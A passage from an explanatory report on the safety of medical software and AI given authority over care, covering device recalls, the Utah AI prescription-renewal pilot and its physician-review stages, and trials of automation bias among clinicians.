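The recall covered 85,863 devices in the United States, and the FDA put it in Class I, its most serious category. When Tandem wrote to customers on 26 March, six weeks after the release, it knew of one injury that had needed medical intervention, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA elevates Tandem Diabetes Care's iPhone app recall after glitches drained insulin pump batteries* (2024). By 15 April, the FDA had counted 224 reported injuries and no deaths. The two figures may not use the same definition of injury, but they suggest that reports can lag far behind a fault that has already reached tens of thousands of people.

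The repair also took more than one update. Tandem told users to install version 2.7.1, but in August it warned that batteries might still be running down after the update, and it released another version on 20 August. In the meantime, wearers had to catch the problem themselves. The company asked them to watch the battery, charge the pump before bed and carry backup supplies.

The fault was an ordinary software defect in an accessory app, and nothing in the FDA's account suggests that the dosing algorithm made a mistake. The defect wasn't a negative side effect of the kind Amodei and colleagues describe, since the app was failing at its own job. It did so much damage because the pump acts continuously on the wearer's behalf, so a loss of power stops treatment without anyone deciding to stop it.

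### Mortality after computerised order entry

Software can also affect patients without choosing any treatment. With computerised order entry, doctors still decide which drugs and tests to order, but they enter the orders on a computer system that sends them to the pharmacy or laboratory. If the hospital makes the system compulsory, an order takes effect only after it has gone through the software.

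A children's hospital in Pittsburgh introduced a computerized system for entering physicians' orders over six days, hoping to reduce errors and deaths. In *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation of a Commercially Sold Computerized Physician Order Entry System*, Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005) compared the 13 months before with the five months after, using records of 1,942 children transferred from other hospitals for specialist care. Mortality rose from 2.80% (39 of 1,394) to 6.57% (36 of 548). At the earlier rate, about 15 of the 548 would have died. After adjustment for other risk factors, the odds of death were 3.28 times as high as before (95% confidence interval 1.94 to 5.55).

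Joseph Carcillo, one of the researchers, suspected that delays in treatment had raised mortality. He said in *Study: Implementation of CPOE can raise mortality* (2006) that a handwritten order took seconds, while computerized orders for a child arriving in intensive care could take 10 to 20 clicks. If the child got worse and needed a different drug, the doctor might find the record locked because the pharmacist was using it. Nurses had previously been able to get urgent drugs from a dispensing machine immediately, but now someone had to enter the order first.

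The hospital had changed a good deal besides the software. Schneider, Spooner and colleagues (2006), in *Perceived Increase in Mortality After Process and Policy Changes Implemented With Computerized Physician Order Entry*, pointed out that staff could no longer send orders until the child had arrived and been registered. The hospital had also moved drug dispensing to a central pharmacy, and doctors and nurses were further apart while orders were being written. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of these changes from the effect of the software.

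Another hospital had different results. In *Computerized Provider Order Entry Implementation*, Del Beccaro, Jeffries and colleagues (2006) studied 2,533 admissions to a children's intensive care unit in the 13 months before and after it adopted order entry. Mortality fell from 4.22% to 3.46% overall, and from 9.6% to 6.29% among the 284 children transferred from elsewhere, the group most like the Pittsburgh patients. Neither change was statistically significant. The researchers attributed their results to careful design, implementation and support.

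Stanford Medicine (2010) reported that hospital-wide mortality at Lucile Packard Children's Hospital in California fell 20% in the 18 months after order entry began in 2007. The estimate was imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.8% to 40%, and the researchers acknowledged that other efforts to improve care may have contributed.

Larger reviews find a benefit from the technology overall. *Effect of electronic records on mortality among patients in hospital and primary healthcare settings* (Bogale, Derseh and colleagues, 2024) covers 54 studies of electronic records, many of which looked at more than order entry. The pooled odds ratio for death was 0.94 (95% confidence interval 0.89 to 0.99), a small reduction. Only two of the studies, the Pittsburgh study and a randomised trial of kidney-injury alerts, reported an increase in risk. The trial's main outcome combined death with dialysis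 and worsening injury.

Computerized order entry seems to have a bigger effect on drug errors. *The effectiveness of computerized order entry at reducing preventable adverse drug events* (2014) pooled studies comparing it with paper orders and linked it to about half as many preventable injuries from medication (risk ratio 0.47, 95% confidence interval 0.31 to 0.71). Only six studies measured those injuries, and the review excluded studies of children.

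These findings don't necessarily conflict. A system can prevent many prescribing mistakes and still delay an urgent drug for a few very sick children. It then lowers e in the formula but adds a delay that the formula leaves out. The Pittsburgh result is too uncertain to establish that order entry killed patients, but Carcillo's account of the delay is specific and plausible. Hospitals had good reason to take it seriously before making such a system the only way to get a drug.

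### Recalls and adverse-event reports

Recall records cover a much wider range of products. A recall may be a correction, such as a software update, or a removal from sale. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI-enabled devices cleared by the FDA to the agency's recall database. They found 182 recall events affecting 60 devices (6.3%). Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of these events. About 43% of the events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the figure for all devices cleared through the same route. That route doesn't require prospective testing on people.

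Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. This fits the idea that skipping tests leaves faults for patients to find, but doesn't prove it. Public companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investor pressure to launch quickly may explain this. Public companies' devices may also be more widely used, so that faults are found sooner.

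*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that 43 of 903 devices (4.8%) had been recalled by August 2024. Recalls affected 12.1% of products that combined software with hardware and 2.1% of standalone software. After adjustment for other features, the combined products had 4.45 times the hazard of recall of standalone software (95% credible interval 1.92 to 10.66).

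This may not be evidence about authority. Software needs hardware to deliver a drug or move an instrument, but hardware also has batteries, connectors and moving parts that can fail, and many combined products only take measurements or images. Neither study recorded whether a device acted by itself or advised someone. Ren and colleagues found that problems with how people used a device were associated with 3.33 times the hazard of recall, although the interval (0.97 to 10.71) just includes no effect.

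Injury reports are even harder to interpret. Manufacturers and hospitals must report certain deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to the FDA, which keeps the reports in a public database called MAUDE. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports linked to 823 AI-enabled devices between 2010 and 2023. Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose meter, accounted for 594 of them. Babic and colleagues do not conclude that these products are unsafe, because their makers may be more diligent about reporting.

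The database doesn't record how often people use each device, so nobody can turn its counts into a rate. Ten reports from a million uses look the same as ten from a hundred. A low count can also be misleading. One patient-monitoring platform had only two reports, but in both cases it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people. The database also misses problems that nobody reports, such as tools that doctors find useless and ignore.

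The causes are just as uncertain. All 943 reports omitted the location of the event, and about a third omitted the date. Two reports were classed as deaths, but their text indicated that the glucose meter had not caused them. Another report described a heart scan analysis that wrongly cleared a patient who later needed urgent care, and the manufacturer traced the mistake to a human analyst.

The reporting system is also poorly suited to the repeated faults that make autonomous systems risky. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that estimates an 80% chance of disease for each of 100 patients, when only 30 of them have it. The device is clearly wrong about the group, but no single patient's result is evidence of a malfunction, because a patient with an 80% chance of disease can still be healthy. There may therefore be nothing for anyone to report.

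A sharp rise in reports of malfunctions and injuries can prove little about their cause, as the case of the TruDi Navigation System shows. TruDi shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations, and its maker added machine learning in 2021. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by Tuoi Tre News, found that the FDA had received eight reports of malfunctions or injuries in the roughly three years before the change and at least 100 afterwards. The later reports described injuries to at least 10 people. Two patients who had strokes are suing and allege that the AI contributed.

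The reports are unconfirmed, and TruDi's current owner says no credible evidence links the device or its AI to any injury. The period after the change was longer, the number of operations is unknown, and the FDA sometimes receives several reports about one incident. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports on AI-enabled devices between 2021 and October 2025, of which at least 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming.

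The allegations about TruDi, if true, would complicate the distinction between advice and action. The system is advisory because the surgeon holds the instrument and makes every movement. But a surgeon who can't see the tip of the instrument may have no other way to check its position, so c could be close to zero even though a person makes the final decision.

### A randomised trial of less review

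A randomised trial avoids many of these problems, because researchers know how many people took part and can compare similar groups. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports on a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening in about 106,000 women. In the standard group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other group, AI influenced whether one or two radiologists read it and supported their reading. The software had authority over how much human review each scan received, but radiologists still made the diagnosis.

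Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% in the standard group, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screening rounds were 12% less common in the AI group, but that difference could be due to chance. In interim results, the radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower with AI, as the medical news service ecancer noted in January 2026.

This trial is much stronger evidence than a count of recalls, and it counts against the view that fewer human checks must mean more missed disease. The software's help in reading scans apparently made up for the loss of many second readings, although the trial can't separate the two effects. Finding more cancers doesn't always prevent harm, since some cancers found by screening would never have caused symptoms. At least one radiologist still read every scan, so the result applies to a system with reduced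 review, where c is lower but not zero.

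## Widening authority in stages, the Utah prescription pilot

Utah plans less human review than the Swedish trial kept, in a pilot with Doctronic, a company that runs a medical chatbot and a video-visit service. Doctronic's software renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. Physicians at first check every renewal before it goes out, then check them afterwards, and finally check only a sample.

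Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office and the relevant regulator can together temporarily waive state rules so that a company can test an AI product. The office, the state's licensing division and Doctronic signed a 12-month agreement in October 2025. Prescription renewals began that December, according to The Salt Lake Tribune (2026), and the state announced the pilot in January 2026.

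### What the software may do

Renewing a prescription normally takes a licensed prescriber. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed despite its title, the licensing division promised not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice when the software authorises a renewal. The division also waived some telehealth rules, including the duty to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient. If the physician named on the renewals relies on the software and has no direct contact with the patient, the division won't pursue that physician for unprofessional conduct merely for being the named prescriber. Federal law still applies, and injured patients keep their legal remedies against the company.

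The software's scope is narrow. The agreement lists 192 medicines for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, and the software can only renew existing prescriptions from a licensed clinician, for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a drug or change a dose. The list excludes controlled substances, injectables and short courses of antibiotics. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), it also excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) points out that the list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, and sacubitril-valsartan, a heart failure drug, which both need blood tests for safe use.

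A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The software then checks Surescripts, a national database of dispensed prescriptions. It asks the patient what the drug is for and whether it is working, and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent tests. If the answers fit its guidelines, it approves the renewal. It must escalate the case to a physician if the database shows a newer prescription at a different dose, if the information conflicts, or if the patient's condition suggests a complication. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

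### When a physician looks at the case

Early press accounts disagreed about the physicians' role, and none matched the signed agreement. In *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs, physicians warn*, Nolan (2026) wrote that the system could prescribe without a doctor's oversight. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* described physicians reviewing the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program* described a clinician overseeing the first 250 refills and the company then sampling 10%.

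| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 in total | Every renewal, before the pharmacy receives it |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The state later tightened the first threshold. Under the revised rule in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines needs its own 250 filled prescriptions and the office's approval before it can leave phase 1. The agreement sorts the medicines into nine classes. If those are the groups, physicians will have to check 2,250 prescriptions in advance for the whole list to leave phase 1, up from 250 in the original plan.

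The biggest change in authority comes between phases 1 and 2. A physician still sees every case in phase 2, but the patient may already be taking the medicine, so the physician can stop a mistake from continuing but can't always prevent it. In the formula for harmful actions, c falls to the share of errors that a pharmacist or patient catches. The 2025 agreement lists benchmarks for moving to phase 2, such as how often physicians agree with the software, but doesn't set a figure that Doctronic has to reach.

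### The results so far

The state released five months of results in May 2026. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and judged 31% of the escalations overcautious. For every 1,000 requests, the results are roughly as follows.

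| Software's decision | Physician's judgement | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 655 |
| Renew | Wanted more information, such as laboratory results | 65 |
| Escalate | Agreed | 193 |
| Escalate | Thought it overcautious | 87 |

If the software had been acting alone, about 65 patients in every 1,000 would have received medicine without information that a physician wanted. Most would probably have come to no harm. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reports that in the pilot's first three months Doctronic rated its disagreements with physicians as ranging from no risk to minor-to-moderate risk. Some of the disagreement may also be the ordinary kind between doctors. The office's slides for the medical licensing board, State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, report that clinicians agreed with the software as often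 as they agreed with each other.

The 87 overcautious escalations took up physicians' time and made patients wait. The office said it welcomed this caution in a new system and was in no hurry to reduce it. That seems wise, because if a developer loosened the escalation rules to prevent those cases, the system could also fail to escalate some of the 193 that did need a physician.

On October 22, the public radio station KUER published data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project had obtained from the state. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, Doctronic received 2,317 refill requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600, or about a quarter, far below the 72% in the May results. The two percentages may not be comparable, since people can abandon a request, fail the identity check or ask for a drug that isn't on the list. With fewer than 600 renewals completed,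 at most two groups of medicines could have passed the threshold of 250.

Doctronic has reported 97% agreement with physicians and no adverse events. Ten volunteer clinicians were reviewing the data for the state in the autumn. Thirteen of the reviewed renewals raised safety concerns, and in each of them both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI. If all 13 were among the fewer than 600 renewals that the AI completed, the rate is above 2%. These concerns don't mean that any patient was injured, but this kind of disagreement is more worrying than a single physician wanting another blood test.

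### How much 250 reviews can show

Suppose that physicians review n renewals and find no errors. If the true error rate is p and each case is independent, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate that remains plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The upper bound on the error rate is about 1.2% after 250 reviews with no errors, and about 0.24% after 1,250. If the software went on to handle 100,000 renewals, a clean record in phase 1 would be consistent with up to about 1,200 errors, and a clean record through phase 2 with up to about 240.

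The threshold is still useful for catching software that makes frequent mistakes. If 5% of renewals were wrong, the chance of seeing no errors in 250 reviews would be about three in a million. It is much weaker evidence that serious errors are rare, and even the limits of 1.2% and 0.24% depend on favourable assumptions:

- Physicians recognise every error. If they notice 80% of them, the limit after 250 reviews rises from 1.2% to 1.5%. If they notice 42%, it rises to 2.8%.
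- The software stays the same. After a substantial update, the earlier reviews describe a product that patients are no longer using.
- Future cases resemble the reviewed ones. About 40 cardiovascular medicines share one class, and a few common ones could make up most of its 250 reviews. If a less common drug came up only five times, five clean reviews would be compatible with an error rate as high as 45% for that drug.

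The new rule of 250 per group helps with the last of these, because the original 250 requests could have included almost none for anticoagulants, for example. The calculation also assumes a record with no errors, which Doctronic doesn't have if a physician's disagreement counts as an error.

Sampling in phase 3 would be slow to reveal a decline. Suppose the software handles 1,000 renewals a month and physicians check 50 of them. If 1% of the renewals are wrong, the physicians will find no errors in about 60% of months. Complaints from patients and pharmacists might reveal a problem sooner.

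### Agreement with physicians and patient outcomes

Even perfect agreement between the AI and physicians wouldn't show that patients were safe, because the physicians in the May results judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. If a patient doesn't mention newly diagnosed kidney disease, the AI and the physician can both wrongly approve a renewal.

In its memo, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy listed information that a full health record may contain but a pharmacy database lacks, such as kidney tests, blood pressure trends, a recent pregnancy, and a hospital's note that it had stopped the drug. Drug Topics (2026) quotes the criticism that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, but the software can't. Jaiswal, Gorijavolu and colleagues wrote in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that "rules cannot escalate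 on data the system does not see" (quoted in Nonalgorithmic). The AI Clinician had the same weakness with unrecorded fluid losses.

Disagreement doesn't prove harm either. A physician who insists on a blood test may be right, or may needlessly leave someone without medicine for a week. To find out, researchers would have to compare Doctronic's patients over time with similar people who renewed in the usual way. After about three months, the office said it lacked robust evidence of benefit and had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases.

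The report of no adverse events is also weak evidence of safety. The agreement requires Doctronic to report any bad outcome it learns of, but a patient hospitalized with internal bleeding may never tell the company. And 600 patients are too few to rule out rare harms. Even if someone had followed all of them and found no serious injuries, the true rate of serious injury could be as high as 0.5%.

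### The licensing board's objection

In a letter of 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that every refill requires a new clinical decision about the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that patients who skip this step may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, made much the same argument in May.

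The state refused the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). Officials replied that medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch, that the board's role was advisory, and that a physician was approving every renewal in phase 1, so the programme already met the standard of care. That is a reasonable answer about phase 1, but it does much less to address the board's objection to phases 2 and 3, in which the medicine is dispensed before any physician has approved the renewal.

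The office took the objection more seriously in its memo of 6 May. It considered requiring access to each patient's health record and noted that ordinary renewals often involve little information. Doctors covering for colleagues work through queues of requests, and a Utah pharmacist can give an emergency refill, typically for 30 days, using only the pharmacy's own records. The office conceded that this comparison was not a complete defence, since pharmacists meet their customers and long-term records matter most in chronic disease, which is the pilot's focus.

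It nevertheless decided against a strict requirement. By one estimate, 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and many of them might have no record to share. The office recommended that Doctronic ask patients to share their records or accept a free video visit, and that it note why any patients decline. It also proposed asking patients about bleeding before each renewal of certain anticoagulants, with a physician visit after about 90 days. The state has since removed two drugs from the list, flecainide (for abnormal heart rhythms) and butalbital (for headaches).

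### The case for access

Doctronic charges $4 for a renewal that takes minutes, while a new patient in Utah can wait weeks or months for an appointment. According to the company's proposal, all but five of the state's counties have too few primary care physicians in at least some areas. The shortage may get worse. In KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026), Dan Liljenquist of the hospital system Intermountain Health predicts that up to 40% of today's providers will retire by 2035.

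Supporters also point to the harm people suffer when they don't take their medicine. The office cites estimates of about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States and $100–300 billion in avoidable costs. These figures cover every reason for missing medicine, including cost, side effects and forgetting. The pilot can help only people who miss medicine because they have trouble renewing it, and nobody yet knows how many of Doctronic's users would otherwise have gone without. For someone who would have run out of a blood pressure drug, though, an imperfect renewal may well be safer than none. A fair test of the software has to count that benefit.

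### The FDA, insurance and accountability

The FDA has stayed out of the dispute. In January, it declined to comment and called the issue outside its purview, according to Becker's Hospital Review. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that by July the agency had signalled it didn't plan to intervene. Utah can't waive federal law, and the agreement leaves Doctronic responsible for obtaining any federal permission it needs. The company's executives wouldn't tell The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) whether they had sought the FDA's permission. State officials and the clinicians they consulted therefore did most of the pre-launch safety review.

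In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), Stanford health law professor Michelle Mello found the pilot's contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if its errors injure patients. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), she added that courts haven't settled whether the company bears the responsibility that normally falls on the doctor who signs a prescription, mostly because the question hasn't come before them.

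Doctronic has a malpractice policy that explicitly covers the AI, according to Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026). But the office found a clause in Doctronic's terms of service stating that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and a cap on damages of $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May the office proposed deleting the clause and lifting the cap for renewals. Jaiswal and colleagues still described a damages cap and compulsory individual arbitration in their article at the end of August. The office now states that participating companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must carry malpractice insurance or self-insure.

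Insurance does not settle who deserves blame. The office answers that every renewal carries a licensed physician's name and that licensing standards for these physicians are unchanged. This is hard to reconcile with the 2025 agreement, in which the licensing division gave up some of its power to discipline a physician who is only the named prescriber. In phase 3, that physician will never see most of the renewals issued under their name, and so will have little knowledge of them or control over them.

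### Expansion and scope creep

Mello also warned about scope creep, in which a system gains tasks or powers after approval with less scrutiny than it first received. She argued that once a hospital or state has accepted a tool, its vendor may be able to change it substantially without another full review. Doctronic's agreement leaves some room for this, because the office's director can approve changes to the plan in writing after consulting the licensing division. The changes the state has announced so far have mostly restricted the software, by removing drugs and raising the first threshold.

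The wider programme has grown quickly. Legion Health also has an agreement to refill prescriptions, and on 5 October 2026 the state announced three more pilots. August AI will renew prescriptions from a list of about 148 medicines, according to FOX 13 News' *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), Expect Fitness will use AI to assign diagnosis codes and draft exercise plans for women with pelvic floor problems, and physical therapists will review these at first.

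Nolla Health's pilot widens authority the most, because its software can start a treatment. The app scans the patient's face, scores the acne and chooses from eight creams and gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that physicians will review prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance and for the next 400 afterwards, then at least 10% each month. By the same calculation as before, the error rate could still be about 3% after 100 clean reviews. That rate would be unacceptable for anticoagulants, but it may be acceptable for creams whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling.

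Scrutiny has improved in some respects. Nolla met the licensing board before approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. For pilots like Nolla's that start new treatment, the office requires at least 95% agreement with physicians before it allows review after the fact. Doctronic's 91% in May would not have met that threshold, although its later 97% would.

Each company needed its own agreement, and the newer agreements have stricter terms, so the expansion isn't a clear case of scope creep. But within a year Utah went from letting software renew existing prescriptions to letting it choose new ones, before the volunteer clinicians had finished checking Doctronic's data. The state has also signed framework agreements with Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health that let individual departments propose pilots, which the state approves one by one. In its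 slides, the office asked the licensing board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals.

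## Why a clinician's review catches less than expected

Doctronic's and Nolla's pilots start with physicians checking every prescription, which protects patients only if the physicians notice most of the software's mistakes. Hospitals rely on the same assumption when they call a system advisory and leave the final decision to a doctor. Habli and colleagues argue that this puts the doctor in a dilemma, because the system adds little value if the doctor works out the best treatment independently, and nobody checks the advice if the doctor accepts it blindly.

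A doctor who has already reached an answer may reconsider it when the software disagrees, so working independently can improve accuracy even if it saves no time. Checking an answer can also be quicker than finding one. For example, a radiologist can go straight to a suspicious spot that software has marked on a scan, although this doesn't help find spots the software missed. A recommended vasopressor dose is harder to check because the doctor has to reassess the patient's condition to judge it.

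Most clinicians probably check some recommendations more carefully than others, so the protection they provide depends on how many of the wrong recommendations they check carefully. For this reason, Habli and colleagues say that engineers can't establish the safety of an advisory system without also assessing the clinician who uses it.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and stop looking for evidence against it. A doctor reviewing the suggestion "pneumonia" may take a cough as confirmation and pay less attention to a swollen leg that points to a blood clot.

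Reviewers become complacent gradually. Someone who reviews 50 decisions a day will encounter an error every other day if the software is wrong 1% of the time, but only about once a month if it is wrong 0.1% of the time. After weeks of finding nothing, most people will check less carefully. Reviewers can therefore catch a smaller share of errors when the software is better, although patients may still be safer overall.

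A heavy workload makes both problems worse. A tired or hurried doctor has to save time somewhere, and skipping a check usually has no visible consequence. Clinicians also defer to software more when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education and generative AI.

Even a careful reviewer can check only a limited number of cases a day. A physician who spends five minutes on each case can review 96 in an eight-hour day. If the software makes 960 decisions a day, the physician can either spend 30 seconds on each one or spend five minutes on a tenth of them. Under the second option, a physician who catches 80% of the errors in the reviewed cases catches only 8% of all the errors.

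Finally, clinicians may lose the skill they need to recognise a mistake. A doctor who rarely makes a certain diagnosis unaided may miss the software's error even with plenty of time and a careful reading of the case.

### Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues as providing the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for breast imaging. Each mammogram came with a suggested category. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated the system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

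| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If these results held in a clinic, an inexperienced reader would give a wrong rating after about 80 of every 100 wrong suggestions, and a very experienced reader after about 55. Some of the 12 mammograms may have been hard to rate anyway, and these figures don't show how the radiologists would have rated them without a suggestion.

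*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) also found that training protects against automation bias in breast imaging, with an odds ratio of 0.09. The effect is very large, but the study had only 20 residents, who read written case descriptions instead of images.

Physicians who have learned about AI's weaknesses are also vulnerable to automation bias. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in Pakistan, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports its results. All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the recommendations in three cases contained deliberate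 errors.

Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given a set containing errors. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The group given error-free recommendations also made the correct first-choice diagnosis more often, with an adjusted difference of 18.3 percentage points.

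These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation because they include the three cases in which both groups got sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the flawed recommendations lowered reasoning scores by about 28 points in the other cases. The averages also include participants who never looked at the advice, since only about 70% consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may have helped, but it clearly wasn't enough to prevent the drop in scores.

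Both experiments included far more errors than a hospital would tolerate, in 30% of the later suggestions in one and in half of the cases in the other. Real software should mislead its reviewers less often, but they may also be less alert to each mistake because they will have seen many more correct answers beforehand. The experiments can't show which effect would be larger.

### Whether warnings and explanations help

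*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) tested a warning in a similar trial. Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice again contained deliberate errors in three cases. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light.

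The physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Both groups received flawed advice, so the trial can't show how much of the harm from that advice the warnings undid. It also can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light.

The researchers based the traffic light on the average of ratings from three language models of different families, so other software helped find the errors. This works if the models make different mistakes. If they all learned the same outdated guideline, the light could be green for a wrong answer, giving the physician one more reason to trust that answer.

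*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* concludes that explanations of the software's recommendations don't consistently reduce automation bias and can sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. An explanation lets the reviewer look for flaws in the software's reasons, but a plausible one can also win the reviewer's agreement, and language models write plausible explanations easily. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises a similar worry about fluent, assured language, although none of the studies it identified tested this directly.

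### Detection rates after endoscopists got used to AI

The best-known evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI tools mark possible growths on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool at the end of 2021. From then on, the examination date determined whether the doctor used it.

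The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The share of patients in whom the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 1.5 to 10.5). Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience doesn't explain the fall.

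Loss of skill might explain it. A doctor who is used to a marker appearing on the screen may search less actively when there isn't one. But this was an observational study of one before-and-after change, and other things changed too. The centres performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, 734 of them with AI. Doing more work in the same time could have led to quicker examinations or tired doctors.

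The AI-assisted examinations give another reason for doubt, because doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those patients, below the original 28.4%. If the only change had been that doctors searched less well without the tool, the rate with it should have stayed the same or risen. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have become less attentive in general.

Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures. A change of habit seems more likely, and might be easier to reverse. The study measured how well doctors worked without AI, but didn't test whether they had become worse at noticing the AI's mistakes. It is a good reason for hospitals to keep measuring unaided performance, but weak evidence about how much skill reviewers lose.

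### Dividing responsibility for a diagnosis

If reviewers miss errors because they don't feel responsible for them, a hospital might improve review by making the responsibility clearer. Liu and Wu tested this idea in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (2026). They randomly assigned 105 licensed physicians in China to four groups and analysed the 96 who passed the attention checks, 24 in each group.

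Every physician worked through ten written cases adapted from the national licensing examination. For each case, they gave a diagnosis and rated their confidence, then saw GPT-5.2's diagnosis and reasoning. They could revise their diagnosis if it differed from GPT-5.2's; otherwise, they went on to the next case.

The groups differed only in what they read about responsibility. One group read that the physician was fully responsible, and a second read that the physician and the AI's developers were equally responsible. A third group saw reminders of accountability when the physician and the AI disagreed, an arrangement Liu and Wu call "dynamic". The control group saw none of these messages.

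| Arrangement | Correct final diagnoses | Gap between confidence and accuracy (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| Physician fully responsible | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Reminders at disagreement | 71.7% | 0.040 |

Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made almost no difference to accuracy, which counts against the view that doctors check more carefully when they alone are blamed. Physicians given equal responsibility were much more poorly calibrated than the control group. They were also less accurate, although that difference could be due to chance (P = .07). The dynamic arrangement raised accuracy by 12.5 percentage points over the control group (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7), or one extra correct diagnosis in every eight cases.

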